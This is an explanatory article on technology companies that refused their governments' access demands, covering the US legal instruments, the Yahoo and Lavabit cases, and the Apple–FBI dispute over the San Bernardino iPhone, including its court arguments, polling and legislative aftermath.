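# Technology firms that refused their own governments' access demands, from Apple v. FBI to AI labs

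## How states compel companies, and what refusal can cost

Governments regularly ask technology companies to hand over a suspect's emails, unlock a phone, or supply software to the armed forces. An access demand is a government's demand that a firm hand over data, build a means of access, allow unrestricted use of a product, or surrender a copy of an asset. Firms usually comply. According to *Developments in the Law* (2018), a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, law enforcement agencies sought evidence from technology companies in thousands of investigations in one six-month period, and the companies' choices strongly affected how easily investigators got it.

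Refusals are rarer, and a few have become public contests between a company and its home state, where it is based and whose courts and officials have the most power over it. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Microsoft fought a US warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its Claude AI models. A firm that dislikes a foreign government's terms can leave that market, though it loses business by doing so. Leaving its home state is harder because its headquarters, most of its staff and its bank accounts are there.

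### Four kinds of access demand

Most demands are for customer data that the firm already holds, such as messages or records. The firm complies by copying the data for the government, and any harm falls mainly on those customers.

A demand goes further when it requires the firm to build something new, such as software that removes a security feature. The firm then objects partly to the labor and partly to the tool, which may also work on other customers' devices.

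Sometimes the government is the customer and wants to use a product without the supplier's limits. The dispute is then over who decides how the government may use a product it has paid for. It need not involve handing over a third party's data.

Finally, a government can demand that a firm hand over an encryption key, a program's source code, or an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Handing over a key or a set of weights gives up more than handing over a customer's emails, because the firm loses its say over every later use.

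A dispute can change from one kind to another. The Lavabit case, described below, began as a demand for records about one email user and became a demand for the encryption keys that protected all users' traffic.

### The legal instruments

US officials have several ways to compel a company, and they differ most in how much a judge sees beforehand.

- A subpoena orders someone to produce documents or to testify. In a criminal investigation prosecutors issue it on behalf of a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. No judge need approve it first; one becomes involved if the recipient objects or refuses.
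- A search warrant comes from a judge, who must find probable cause on sworn evidence. The warrant must describe the place to search and the things to seize.
- The Stored Communications Act, passed in 1986, governs when providers must disclose customers' stored messages and account records. Investigators generally need a warrant for the contents of messages. For many other records a judge can issue an order on a weaker showing, that specific facts make the records relevant to a current investigation.
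- An All Writs Act order also comes from a judge. The statute, first passed in 1789, lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other lawful orders, and how much work a court may demand under it was the issue between Apple and the FBI.
- A national security letter is an FBI demand for certain customer records. The FBI issues it without a judge and usually attaches a gag order, a legal ban on telling the customer or the public about the demand.
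- A foreign-intelligence order rests on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). In the traditional form, a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approves surveillance of a particular target.

Congress added a broader foreign-intelligence power in 2007. Under it, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sent "directives" straight to providers, and the court reviewed the government's general procedures instead of each target. Its successor, Section 702 of FISA, let agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant until it expired on June 12, 2026 (McKinney, *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, 2026). More than a month later, Congress was in no hurry to act, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Providers may still have to comply after a statute expires, however. Directives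 issued under the 2007 law stayed in force after it lapsed, which is how Yahoo lost a case about that law.

These instruments serve investigations and intelligence gathering. When the state wants a product, it uses contracts and procurement rules. These are backed by the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require firms to accept and prioritize contracts for national defense.

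### Why a firm may have to risk contempt

A company that thinks a demand is unlawful can ask a judge to cancel it, through a motion to quash (for a subpoena or warrant) or a motion to vacate (for an order already made). If the judge refuses, the company often cannot appeal right away.

In *United States v. Ryan*, a unanimous Supreme Court held that a man whom prosecutors had ordered to produce the records of five companies doing business in Kenya could not appeal the refusal to quash his subpoena (Brennan, 1971). He could obey, or he could disobey and raise his objections if the government sought to hold him in contempt. Contempt is a court's finding that a party disobeyed its order, enforced by fines or, for individuals, jail. If the court held him in contempt, he could then appeal. The justices reasoned that criminal investigations would stall if every recipient of a subpoena could appeal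 before producing anything.

Brennan allowed exceptions where delaying review would make it impossible. One covers the owner of papers that someone else holds, since a mere custodian "could hardly have been expected to risk a citation for contempt" on the owner's behalf. Technology companies are custodians of this sort, and some risk contempt anyway. *Ryan* concerned a subpoena, but providers resisting warrants have faced much the same choice. Brennan noted that a person who complies can still object if prosecutors use the material against him at trial, but this is little help to a provider that is not being prosecuted.

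Civil contempt fines are meant to coerce, so they accrue until the party complies, and they can grow quickly. In 2023 Twitter obeyed a warrant for Donald Trump's account three days after the court's deadline, while it contested a gag order. The judge had set an escalating fine that started at $50,000 a day, The Washington Times (2023) reported. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2023), upheld the $350,000 total and rejected Twitter's argument that the warrant should have waited until the dispute over the gag order was settled. The sum is small for a company of that size, but the speed is more worrying, because a firm can incur such a fine before any higher court has reviewed its objection.

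### Yahoo's secret case, 2007–2008

The statute gave Yahoo a right to appeal, but the company found that it could not afford to keep refusing while an appeal was decided.

On November 8, 2007, the government served Yahoo with directives under the new Protect America Act, requiring help with warrantless surveillance of people believed to be abroad. Yahoo's lawyer refused by letter the same day. The letter is an exhibit to the *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (declassified in 2014), a sworn statement by a Justice Department official. In most of the letter, Yahoo's lawyer argued that the surveillance raised constitutional problems because it could sweep in Americans without a warrant and had too little judicial review. He also raised Yahoo's own legal risk. The law's immunity for cooperating firms was due to expire in February 2008, while a directive could last a year, and customers were already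 suing telephone companies over other warrantless surveillance. Yahoo wanted a court order partly to protect itself from lawsuits by its own customers.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court upheld the directives on April 25, 2008, and told Yahoo to comply "forthwith". Yahoo said it would not start until the court had ruled on its request for a stay, a pause while it appealed. The Department of Justice, in its *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (declassified in 2014), then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, to begin if Yahoo lost the stay and did not start complying within 24 hours. The docket for *In re Directives to Yahoo Inc* (released in 2014) dates both that motion and the court's denial of the stay to May 9. Yahoo filed a compliance report five days later.

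Yahoo's lawyers calculated in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that continued refusal would have cost the company over $25 million in fines in the first month and over $400 million in the second. By the end of the twelfth week, the fines would have equaled Yahoo's entire 2008 revenue of $7.2 billion, according to a *Washington Post* story carried by the NZ Herald. No court ever imposed the fine, and a judge might not have let it keep doubling for three months, but the threat was enough to make Yahoo supply the data while it appealed. Yahoo lost in August 2008, when Selya (2008), in *In re: Directives*, held for the court of review that foreign-intelligence surveillance of this kind needs no warrant.

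Yahoo lost the case, though it won the point that a provider may argue on the basis of its customers' constitutional rights. It was at a disadvantage because much of the government's evidence was classified and Yahoo's lawyers could not read even a summary. With the court's permission, officials then showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*.

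### Lavabit, 2013

According to the appeal court's opinion in *In re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), Lavabit was a small, privacy-focused email service with more than 400,000 users and a single manager, Ladar Levison.

On June 28, 2013, a magistrate judge authorized the FBI to record who one Lavabit user wrote to, who wrote back, and when, but not the contents of the messages. Levison told agents he did not intend to comply. He let the FBI install its device in July, but encryption made much of the captured data useless, and the government wanted the keys. Lavabit had only five pairs of keys for all its customers, one for each mail protocol, so giving up any of them could expose every customer. Levison offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the order's 60 days, or earlier as his schedule allowed. The government refused because it wanted the data in real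 time and could not have checked his work.

The district court had meanwhile issued a warrant for the keys under the Stored Communications Act, and on August 1 the judge ordered Levison to surrender them by the next afternoon. The judge accepted that the keys would in practice open all users' data, but thought it reasonable to expect the government not to collect it. Once someone else holds the keys, users' only remaining protection is that holder's restraint. Levison handed over an 11-page printout of the keys in 4-point type, largely illegible. On August 5 the court began fining him and his company $5,000 a day. Two days later he gave up the keys in usable form and shut the service down. The digital-rights group EFF, which supported his appeal, says he closed it because he felt he could no longer guarantee his customers' security.

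Levison lost the appeal too, in April 2014, on a procedural ground. He had attended an early hearing without a lawyer and had never told the trial judge that the statutes did not cover encryption keys, so the appeal judges declined to consider the argument. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* notes that the ruling left open whether the state may compel a company to surrender such keys. The fine was $5,000 a day for two days, or about $10,000, and losing the keys did far more than the fine to end the business.

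### The Snowden disclosures

At a hearing in Yahoo's appeal, Judge Morris Arnold asked its lawyer how a secret order could hurt the company when its customers did not know about the monitoring, Lawfare recounts. The question was fair in 2008, but it became much easier to answer after June 5, 2013, when the press began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency. The first showed that the agency had for years ordered telephone companies to hand over Americans' calling records in bulk, according to *Online Service Providers and Surveillance Law Transparency* (2016). Later ones exposed PRISM, the program that gave the agency access to data from Yahoo and other internet firms. Customers now had reason to ask which companies had cooperated, and being seen to resist became commercially valuable. Eight large internet companies published an open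 letter calling for surveillance reform. The Nation's *The Internet Giants Oppose Surveillance—but Only When the Government Does it* treated their campaign with some suspicion because the same firms collect so much data for themselves. Yahoo had fought in 2008 with no expectation of publicity, its former in-house counsel wrote. But when the court papers came out in 2014, its general counsel announced in a public post that Yahoo had refused "unconstitutional and overbroad surveillance", as Feeney (2014) reported in *Yahoo faced steep fines for ignoring government data demands*. Outsiders cannot easily tell why a firm resists, and Rozenshtein (2018), in *Surveillance Intermediaries*, argues that such firms have both financial and ideological incentives to do so.

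### Measuring what a refusal costs

Legal exposure means the penalties and restrictions that the state can legally impose on a firm, including fines, contempt and exclusion from government contracts. The evidence for it comes from statutes, motions and court orders. Penalties that a government requests should be listed separately from those a judge imposes, since the government sought a ruinous fine against Yahoo but the company paid none of it.

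Political backlash is hostility from officials, legislators or the public that goes beyond the legal case. Speeches, boycott calls and opinion polls are evidence of it, but a new law or a cancelled government contract should weigh more than speeches. Some measures count as both legal exposure and backlash. An agency's ban on a supplier, for example, is legal exposure, and it is also evidence of backlash if there is proof that officials chose it to punish a refusal.

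Customer trust is customers' willingness to keep relying on the firm, and their behavior is better evidence of it than their answers to polls. Sales, new accounts, cancellations and renewals count as evidence if they change soon after the refusal and nothing else, such as a new product or a price cut, explains the change. The two early cases provide very little of this evidence, because Yahoo's customers did not learn of its refusal for six years and Levison closed Lavabit before its customers could decide whether to stay.

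## Apple and the FBI, 2015–2016

Unlike Yahoo's case, Apple's dispute with the FBI was public almost from the start. The FBI had the iPhone it wanted to search, a warrant and the owner's consent, but not the passcode, so it asked a court to make Apple write software that would help agents guess it.

### The locked phone

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife shot and killed 14 people and wounded 22 in San Bernardino, California. Both died the same day in a shoot-out with police. On December 3, FBI agents with a search warrant found an iPhone 5c in a car that Farook had used. It was a work phone, and its owner, the county health department, agreed to the search, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016). Investigators wanted to know whom the couple had contacted and where they had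 traveled. They had backups of some of the phone's data from Apple's iCloud service, but the latest was from October 19, about six weeks before the attack.

When courts ordered it to, Apple had routinely extracted data from iPhones running systems earlier than iOS 8, which it could do without the passcode. It changed the design in iOS 8 and told customers that it could no longer bypass their passcodes, so answering such warrants was "not technically feasible". This is technical inability, meaning that the firm has designed its product so that it lacks the keys or tools to comply. Farook's phone ran iOS 9, so Apple could not simply extract the data. But Apple still controlled the operating system, and the FBI's request depended on Apple's ability to replace it with a weaker version.

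### What the order required

This kind of iPhone encrypts its files using both the user's passcode and a secret number unique to the phone and built into it at the factory. Agents had to guess the passcode on the phone itself, because a faster computer with a copy of the files would lack the secret number.

Apple's software made this impractical. If the auto-erase feature was on, ten wrong guesses in a row would permanently destroy the material needed to decrypt the files. The county had issued the phone with auto-erase on, and the latest backup showed it still on. The phone also imposed waits between guesses, reaching an hour after the ninth, and someone had to type each guess by hand.

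On February 16, 2016, the Justice Department applied for an order under the All Writs Act, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed one that day without first hearing from Apple. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple's help to achieve three results:

- disable auto-erase, whether or not it was on;
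- let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, by cable or wireless link;
- add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself imposed.

The order suggested that Apple supply a signed software image, a file that starts up the phone. The file would run from temporary memory and leave the stored operating system and Farook's data unchanged. Apple would write the phone's unique identifier into it so that it worked only on that phone. Apple could do the work at its own premises and give the FBI remote access, or use another method if the government agreed. It could report its reasonable costs, and it had five business days to ask the court for relief if it thought compliance would be unreasonably burdensome.

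Without the software delays, the only limit on guessing would be the time the phone takes to test a passcode, usually estimated at about 80 milliseconds. At that rate, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 13 minutes, and trying all million six-digit codes would take about 22 hours. On average, agents would find the right code in half that time. With auto-erase on, they had only ten guesses, a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a random four-digit code. With auto-erase off but an hour's delay before every guess, trying all the four-digit codes would have taken about 14 months.

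The order would not have weakened the encryption, so it would have done little against a strong passcode. Farook's passcode was numeric, but a six-character code of lowercase letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possibilities, and trying them all would take around five and a half years.

The FBI might have been able to write such software, but the phone would not have run it, because iPhones run only software that carries Apple's digital signature. Apple produces the signature with a secret key, and the phone can check it. When Apple signs an operating system, the signature also covers the identifier of the phone that will receive it. If a thief stole the FBI's version and changed the identifier, the signature would no longer be valid, and the altered copy would not run on another iPhone with intact security.

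The Justice Department relied on this design when it denied that it was asking for a master key, and it seems to have been right on that narrow technical point. Apple had more reason to worry about repeated demands. Once it had written the software, adapting and signing a copy for the next phone would take much less work, and prosecutors elsewhere already had phones they wanted unlocked.

### The refusal becomes public

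Apple responded with a public letter warning that someone could use the software "over and over again, on any number of devices". On February 19, before Apple's five business days had run out, the U.S. Department of Justice filed a motion to compel. *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc* (2016) accused Apple of "publicly repudiating" the order out of concern for its business model and brand. Prosecutors also conceded that the motion was not legally necessary, since an order already existed, and said they had filed it to give Apple the hearing it wanted.

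Apple asked Pym to vacate the order on February 25. "This is not a case about one isolated iPhone", its lawyers wrote, as quoted in Good Morning America's *Apple Files to Vacate Court Order in San Bernardino iPhone Case* (2016). A few days later the company filed its *Notice of Objections to February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) in case the court's rules also required a formal objection. Apple refused loudly in public, but in court it followed convention by using the procedure that the order had offered.

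Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo were among the companies that filed briefs supporting Apple, according to Clearinghouse's case record, *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. Lavabit also filed one. Judge Pym set a hearing for March 22.

### The three factors

Both sides argued mainly about *United States v. New York Telephone*, a 1977 Supreme Court decision. The FBI, investigating a gambling operation, wanted to install a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialed from a telephone line. It could not find a place to hide the device from the suspects, and the telephone company declined to provide one of its own lines. The Court held that the All Writs Act allowed a judge to order the company to help. Later courts have drawn three factors from the decision: how close the company is to the matter under investigation, how much the order burdens it, and how necessary its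 help is.

#### Closeness

Apple argued that it was nothing like a telephone monopoly. It said it had sold a product and was no more connected to the buyer's later crimes than any other manufacturer would be.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel*, filed on March 10, 2016, argued that Apple still had close ties to the iPhones it sold. Apple licensed its operating system to users rather than selling it, decided which programs an iPhone could run, sent the phone updates, and collected data from it. It had been in contact with Farook's phone as late as October 2015. Prosecutors added that Apple, unlike the telephone company, had designed its product to keep the police out and had advertised that barrier.

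Under this argument, the more control a company keeps over a product to protect its customers, the more closely it is connected to what those customers do, and the more easily the government can compel its help. A company could avoid this only by giving up that control, which is what the government least wanted Apple to do.

#### Burden

In its motion, quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread Apple Response* (2016), Apple estimated that complying with the order would take six to ten engineers and other employees a "very substantial portion of their time" for two to four weeks. That is 12 to 40 person-weeks if everyone worked on it full time. The work would include new code, documentation, testing and a log of the whole process, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). Apple said that if demands multiplied, it would have to create full-time positions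 in what amounted to a new "hacking" department.

Prosecutors replied that Apple had more than 100,000 employees and took in over $200 billion a year, and that the government would reimburse it. Apple's case was weak if labor was the only burden that counted, so its lawyers had to persuade the judge to consider others.

Apple first argued that no court had ever used the All Writs Act to make a private company build software. The U.S. Department of Justice called this false and cited *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 decision of the federal appeals court for the western states, which bound Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym. That court had upheld an order requiring a telephone company to program twelve computers to trace incoming calls. The precedent helped the government, but less than it claimed, because tracing calls did not require the company to weaken a security feature it had sold to customers. The judges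 had also warned against reading their decision to authorize "the wholesale imposition upon private, third parties of duties" under search warrants.

Apple also said that compliance would damage customers' trust and expose other iPhones to criminals. Prosecutors answered that both telephone companies had made similar arguments about their customers and lost. They added that Apple already protected its source code and signing key, so it could protect this software too.

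Apple predicted that if it helped the FBI, it would have no choice but to give the same help to repressive regimes. Prosecutors replied that such pressure came from Apple's decision to do business abroad. They pointed out that China had requested information about more than 4,000 iPhones in the first half of 2015, and that Apple had produced data 74 percent of the time. But Apple feared demands to build tools, not requests for information. Neither side could show what a foreign government would do after an American ruling.

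Apple and prosecutors disagreed most sharply over whether the court should weigh all the demands likely to follow or only the one for this phone. Prosecutors had some precedent for the narrower view, since in 1977 the Supreme Court had considered only the burden of the order under review, even though it knew the telephone company would face more like it. But the government was also seeking Apple's help with locked devices in about a dozen other cases, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that the case was about a single phone.

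In a footnote to their March brief, prosecutors wrote that the FBI could also spare Apple's programmers by changing the software itself, if it had Apple's source code and private signing key. They had not asked for these because they thought Apple would find the request "less palatable", but said Apple might prefer it. They cited the appeals court's ruling against Lavabit. Two pages later they called the code and key "the keys to the kingdom" and assured the judge that the government had not requested them. Requesting both would have been a far larger demand than the one in the order, because the FBI could then have made software for other iPhones without asking Apple again.

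#### Necessity

Apple argued that the government had to show there was "no conceivable way" to search the phone without Apple's help. It also blamed the FBI for losing an easier way to get the phone's data. In the hours after the attack, the county had reset the password to Farook's iCloud account to access existing backups, which prevented the phone from making a new backup on its own.

Prosecutors said the reset had made no difference. Agents had found the phone switched off, and a restarted iPhone does not back itself up until someone enters the passcode. Farook also seemed to have turned off automatic backups, and some data, such as a record of recent keystrokes, would not have been in a backup anyway. Prosecutors also argued that the Supreme Court could not have required absolute necessity in 1977, because the FBI could have installed its own pen register in that case, though not discreetly.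 Whatever the standard, they wrote, undisputed evidence showed that the FBI could not unlock the phone without Apple.

### Congress and the Constitution

Apple objected more broadly to a court settling the matter at all. It cited the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which requires telephone carriers to build networks that police can tap. The act does not let law enforcement agencies dictate the design of a manufacturer's equipment, and Congress had never extended it to cases like this one. Prosecutors replied that the act concerns the interception of calls and messages in transit, not data stored on a phone, and that its limits apply only to powers the same law grants. They also argued that judges could infer nothing from a bill's failure, since legislators may abandon a proposal because they think existing law already covers the issue.

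Motherboard's *Here's Apple's Legal Response to the FBI* noted that Apple also raised constitutional defenses under the First and Fifth Amendments. Apple argued under the First that computer code is speech, that the government may not compel anyone to speak, and that the order would make the company write a message at odds with its views on security and privacy.

The U.S. Department of Justice replied that courts routinely compel speech, as when they order witnesses to testify, and that Apple itself had once asked a court to make Samsung produce source code. It also argued that code controlling how many guesses a user gets is a working part of a machine, expresses no opinion, and would not be read by anyone outside Apple. Prosecutors relied most on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court held that law schools could be required to host military recruiters despite their objections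 to military policy, because the requirement governed the schools' conduct and affected their speech only incidentally.

These are good answers to the charge that Apple would be forced to send a public message, but weaker answers to the underlying complaint about being made to do work one thinks is wrong. Apple came closer to that complaint when it argued under the Fifth Amendment that conscripting a company in this way was so arbitrary that it denied due process. Prosecutors called the word "arbitrary" ludicrous because Apple was getting a full hearing, and said no precedent recognized a right not to develop source code.

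### The Brooklyn ruling

On February 29, while these arguments were under way, a New York judge ruled for Apple in a different case. In *Memorandum and Order*, Orenstein (2016) refused to make the company unlock an iPhone that belonged to Jun Feng, a drug suspect who had since pleaded guilty.

Apple at first cooperated in the Brooklyn case. Feng's phone ran iOS 7, so Apple could open it with little effort. The company had done this for the government at least 70 times, and in October 2015 it supplied technical wording for the order it expected to receive. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein declined to sign the order without hearing from Apple first. Apple discussed only whether the work was feasible and burdensome until he asked for its view of the law. By February 2016, partly because of Orenstein's question, Apple was objecting to such orders wherever it received them.

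Orenstein relied mainly on the wording of the All Writs Act, which allows only orders "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The government read this to permit anything Congress had not forbidden. Orenstein imagined the president proposing a bill to authorize orders of this kind and every member of Congress voting against it. Under that reading, a judge could still issue the order the next day, because the vote would prohibit nothing. He thought this absurd, and probably unconstitutional, since it would let courts give the executive a power that the legislature had refused. He noted that Congress had held hearings on the subject for years without acting. On the day the government filed its application in Brooklyn, the FBI's director had told a Senate committee that the administration was not seeking legislation.

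In case he was wrong about the statute, he went through the three factors as well:

- On closeness, he found that Feng had used his own property, not Apple's, and that Apple was not obstructing anyone. It was "merely declining to offer assistance". If licensing software made a company responsible, almost any maker of a connected device would be within reach.
- On burden, he accepted that opening one older phone was little work, but he counted future requests and harms that were not financial. The Supreme Court had remarked in 1977 that pen registers were not "offensive" to the telephone company, which would have been irrelevant if only money mattered. He had asked prosecutors whether a court could make a drug company supply lethal injection drugs against its conscience, and they offered no principle that would prevent it.
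- On necessity, he found that the government had contradicted itself. In another Brooklyn case it had told a court that Homeland Security had technology to get past an iPhone passcode. It now said that the method might destroy the data on Feng's phone. Orenstein concluded that it had not proved that it needed Apple.

The Brooklyn request was much easier for Apple to meet than the California one because it required no new software. A judge who accepted Orenstein's reasoning would have had even more reason to reject Pym's order, but a magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The government renewed its application in Brooklyn after losing, according to Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*, and attacked the ruling in its California brief.

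The government's best argument against Orenstein's ruling was that the Supreme Court had already rejected his view. When the Court decided *New York Telephone* in 1977, Congress had passed no law on pen registers. The dissenting justices wanted to wait for one, but the majority upheld the order. Orenstein answered that the majority had also taken care to show that Congress approved of pen registers. This is a real difference between the cases, but a higher court could have gone either way on how much it mattered. Prosecutors also wrongly said that Orenstein had not mentioned *Mountain Bell*. A footnote in his ruling cites it as a call-tracing case that resembled *New York Telephone* rather than the case before him.

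### The outside vendor

Apple filed its last brief on March 15 (Apple, 2016). The next day, an outside company told the FBI that it might be able to open the phone. The company demonstrated its method to FBI leaders on March 20, and on March 21, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay. On March 28, the government told the court that it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help.

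The timing made some people suspect that the FBI had been able to open the phone all along. One of them, senior FBI official Amy Hess, worried that she or the director, James Comey, had given Congress false testimony. Her concerns led to an investigation by the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), the office's report, cleared the officials of lying but described a poor search for a way to open the phone.

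The FBI unit that examined seized devices, mainly for criminal cases, led the effort on Farook's phone. Another unit, the Remote Operations Unit, did computer hacking, and its chief believed that a long-standing policy drew a "line in the sand" against using its classified tools in criminal cases. He told investigators that nobody asked for his help until a managers' meeting on February 11, two days after Comey had testified that the FBI could not get into the phone. He started calling vendors only after that meeting, although he already knew that one of them was almost 90 percent of the way to a method for getting into phones of this model and operating system. The vendor had put the remaining work aside but made it a priority at his request. Five days after the meeting, the government told Pym that only Apple could help.

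The chief of the first unit said that his senior engineer had checked with "everybody", but he did not know whether that included the hacking unit, and nobody had kept records. His unit had not asked its partners to consult their vendors. When the vendor succeeded, the chief was annoyed that the case against Apple could not continue, and he asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" Hess feared that the chief had kept quiet about a solution to win a legal precedent. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had hidden an existing capability, but said that the chief might not have been interested in every possible technique. The inspector general also said that FBI leaders and prosecutors should have known about the vendor's progress before deciding whether to sue.

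The FBI disputed part of this account, saying that there had been no delay and that a vendor representative had later described developing the method independently and then approaching the bureau. The inspector general preferred the hacking unit chief's testimony, which two other officials supported. The published report does not name the vendor or give the price.

The inspector general concluded that the testimony to Congress and the "initial court filings" were accurate when made, because the FBI had no working method at the time. That is fair to the people who made the statements, who were repeating what they had been told. The conclusion is less reassuring about the March 10 brief, in which prosecutors told the court that "Apple alone" could remove the barriers on the phone. About a month before that brief, an FBI manager had asked the vendor to finish its work. The FBI still could not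 open the phone on March 10, but the claim that only Apple could help no longer held less than a week later. Judges rely most heavily on the government's word when they assess necessity, and in this case the officials who gave that word did not know what another part of their own division was doing.

### What the courts left undecided

On March 29, Pym cancelled her original order and denied both sides' motions as moot in a one-page order that did not discuss the law (*Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). She never decided whether the All Writs Act lets a court make a company write software to defeat its own security, whether damage to customers' trust counts as a burden, or whether Apple's constitutional arguments were valid. No court considered whether the government could demand the source code and signing key instead. In later disputes, Apple could cite Orenstein's ruling and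 the government could cite *Mountain Bell*, but neither had a decision about a phone like Farook's.

No court held Apple in contempt. The dispute never reached that stage because the February order allowed Apple to object, and prosecutors responded by seeking a second order rather than penalties. In the end, the only legal consequence for Apple was the cost of about six weeks of litigation. If Pym had ruled against it, Apple would have had to comply, seek a stay while it appealed, or risk contempt. It never faced that choice because the vendor succeeded in unlocking the phone.

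## Apple after San Bernardino, 2016–2026

The FBI dropped its case before any court could penalize Apple, so any further consequences of the refusal had to come from voters, politicians or customers. Apple later redesigned its products so that it could give investigators less help, and officials in Washington and London pressed it to keep or restore its access to users' data.

### What Americans thought

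Pollsters began asking about the dispute the day after the order. In Rasmussen Reports' *Is Apple Right To Challenge The FBI?* (2016), 50 percent of likely voters disagreed with Apple's decision and 36 percent agreed. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2016), interviewers told respondents that Apple had refused to help the FBI get information off a terrorist's iPhone, and that Apple believed the privacy of all its customers was potentially at stake.

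Two polls from the following days seemed to contradict each other. Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* (2016) put the FBI ahead by 13 points, while Ipsos' *Apple and the FBI Topline* (2016), a poll for Reuters, put Apple ahead by 11. Before asking whether Apple should unlock the phone, Pew's interviewers told people, in random order, that the FBI considered access to it an important part of its investigation and that Apple thought unlocking it could compromise other users' security. Ipsos gave only Apple's argument, at greater length, mentioning hackers, data breaches and future cases with no link to national security. It then asked whether people agreed with Apple's decision to oppose the court order.

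iMediaEthics' *Dueling Polls by Pew and Reuters/Ipsos* blamed the wording of both questions for the contradiction. Ipsos's was the more lopsided, since, as The Daily Dot pointed out, it never explained why the government wanted access. Pew's had a different flaw. KPBS's *Poll* (2016) noted that the court had not told Apple to unlock the phone, only to help the FBI get past its defenses. "Unlocking" one phone sounds like a smaller favor than writing software to weaken it.

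Wording probably explains most, but not all, of the gap. Rasmussen also gave only Apple's argument, and its respondents still sided with the FBI. However, its question was shorter and mentioned the massacre but not hackers. The samples also differed, because Rasmussen and Pew polled by telephone while Ipsos used online panels. Only a poll that used both wordings on the same sample could separate these effects.

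The result was closer in March, when 47 percent of voters in an NBC News/Wall Street Journal poll opposed cooperation and 42 percent favored it, according to Chew (2016), *A New Poll Shows the Apple-Government Fight Has Split America*. The poll offered an argument for each side, according to NBC News Clone's *Americans Divided on Whether Apple Should Help FBI*, an adapted copy of NBC's story. One argument appealed to national security, and the other warned that the Justice Department would use the tool in unrelated cases and that it might help hackers or foreign governments. A CBS News/New York Times poll then put the FBI narrowly ahead, according to CBS News' *Apple isn't backing down on iPhone privacy battle*.

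| Poll (2016) | Respondents | Sided with the FBI | Sided with Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen, February 17–18 | 1,000 likely voters | 50% | 36% |
| Pew, February 18–21 | 1,002 adults | 51% | 38% |
| Ipsos for Reuters, February 19–23 | 1,284 adults | 35% | 46% |
| NBC News/Wall Street Journal, March 3–6 | 1,200 registered voters | 42% | 47% |
| CBS News/New York Times, mid-March | more than 1,000 people | 50% | 45% |

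The questions in the table differ too much to show a swing toward Apple, but the NBC News/Wall Street Journal pollsters did repeat one broader question from December 2015. Geller reported in *More Americans support Apple than FBI in iPhone battle, poll shows* that the share worried that the government would not go far enough to track terrorists had fallen eight points, to 47 percent, while the share worried that it would go too far had risen four points, to 44 percent. Apple's arguments may have contributed, but the December poll was also taken within days of the attack, when fear of terrorism was high.

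Many people accepted Apple's prediction that unlocking the phone would set a precedent and still wanted it to help. In the CBS News/New York Times poll, more than eight in ten respondents thought a precedent at least somewhat likely (Gruber, 2016), yet half wanted Apple to unlock the phone.

Neither party's voters gave politicians a clear reason to punish Apple. Pew found that 56 percent of Republicans and 55 percent of Democrats favored unlocking the phone. In the Ipsos poll, 54 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans backed Apple, according to AppleInsider's *New poll says public sides with Apple over FBI*. Independents favored Apple by 58 to 28 percent in the NBC News/Wall Street Journal poll.

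The views of Apple's own customers matter most here, because Apple had said it was acting to protect them. Among the 333 iPhone owners in Pew's survey, 47 percent wanted Apple to unlock the phone and 43 percent did not, a gap too small to show which view was more common in a sample of that size.

### A boycott call and a failed bill

On February 19, three days after the order, Donald Trump, then the leading candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, told a rally in South Carolina to boycott Apple until it gave the authorities what they wanted. He also promised on Twitter to use only his Samsung phone until Apple complied.

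A bill from the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, the Republican Richard Burr and the Democrat Dianne Feinstein, threatened Apple more seriously. They published a draft in April 2016, two weeks after the FBI withdrew. If a company's own product had encrypted data sought under a court order, the bill would have required the company to hand over the data in readable form or give whatever technical help was necessary to make it readable. The draft said that the government could not dictate any particular design, but a company that had designed a phone it could not open would have been unable to comply, so in practice the bill would have outlawed such phones.

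Police groups supported the bill, and the idea behind it had some public support. Nextgov (2016) cited a late-2015 poll in which about 60 percent of Americans agreed that companies should not develop technology that keeps law enforcement out of online conversations. But the same article quoted *Fast Company* as calling the bill "D.O.A." (dead on arrival). A senator had promised a filibuster, the House was unwilling, President Obama seemed likely to veto it, and Silicon Valley and privacy groups were united against it. The Senate never voted on the draft.

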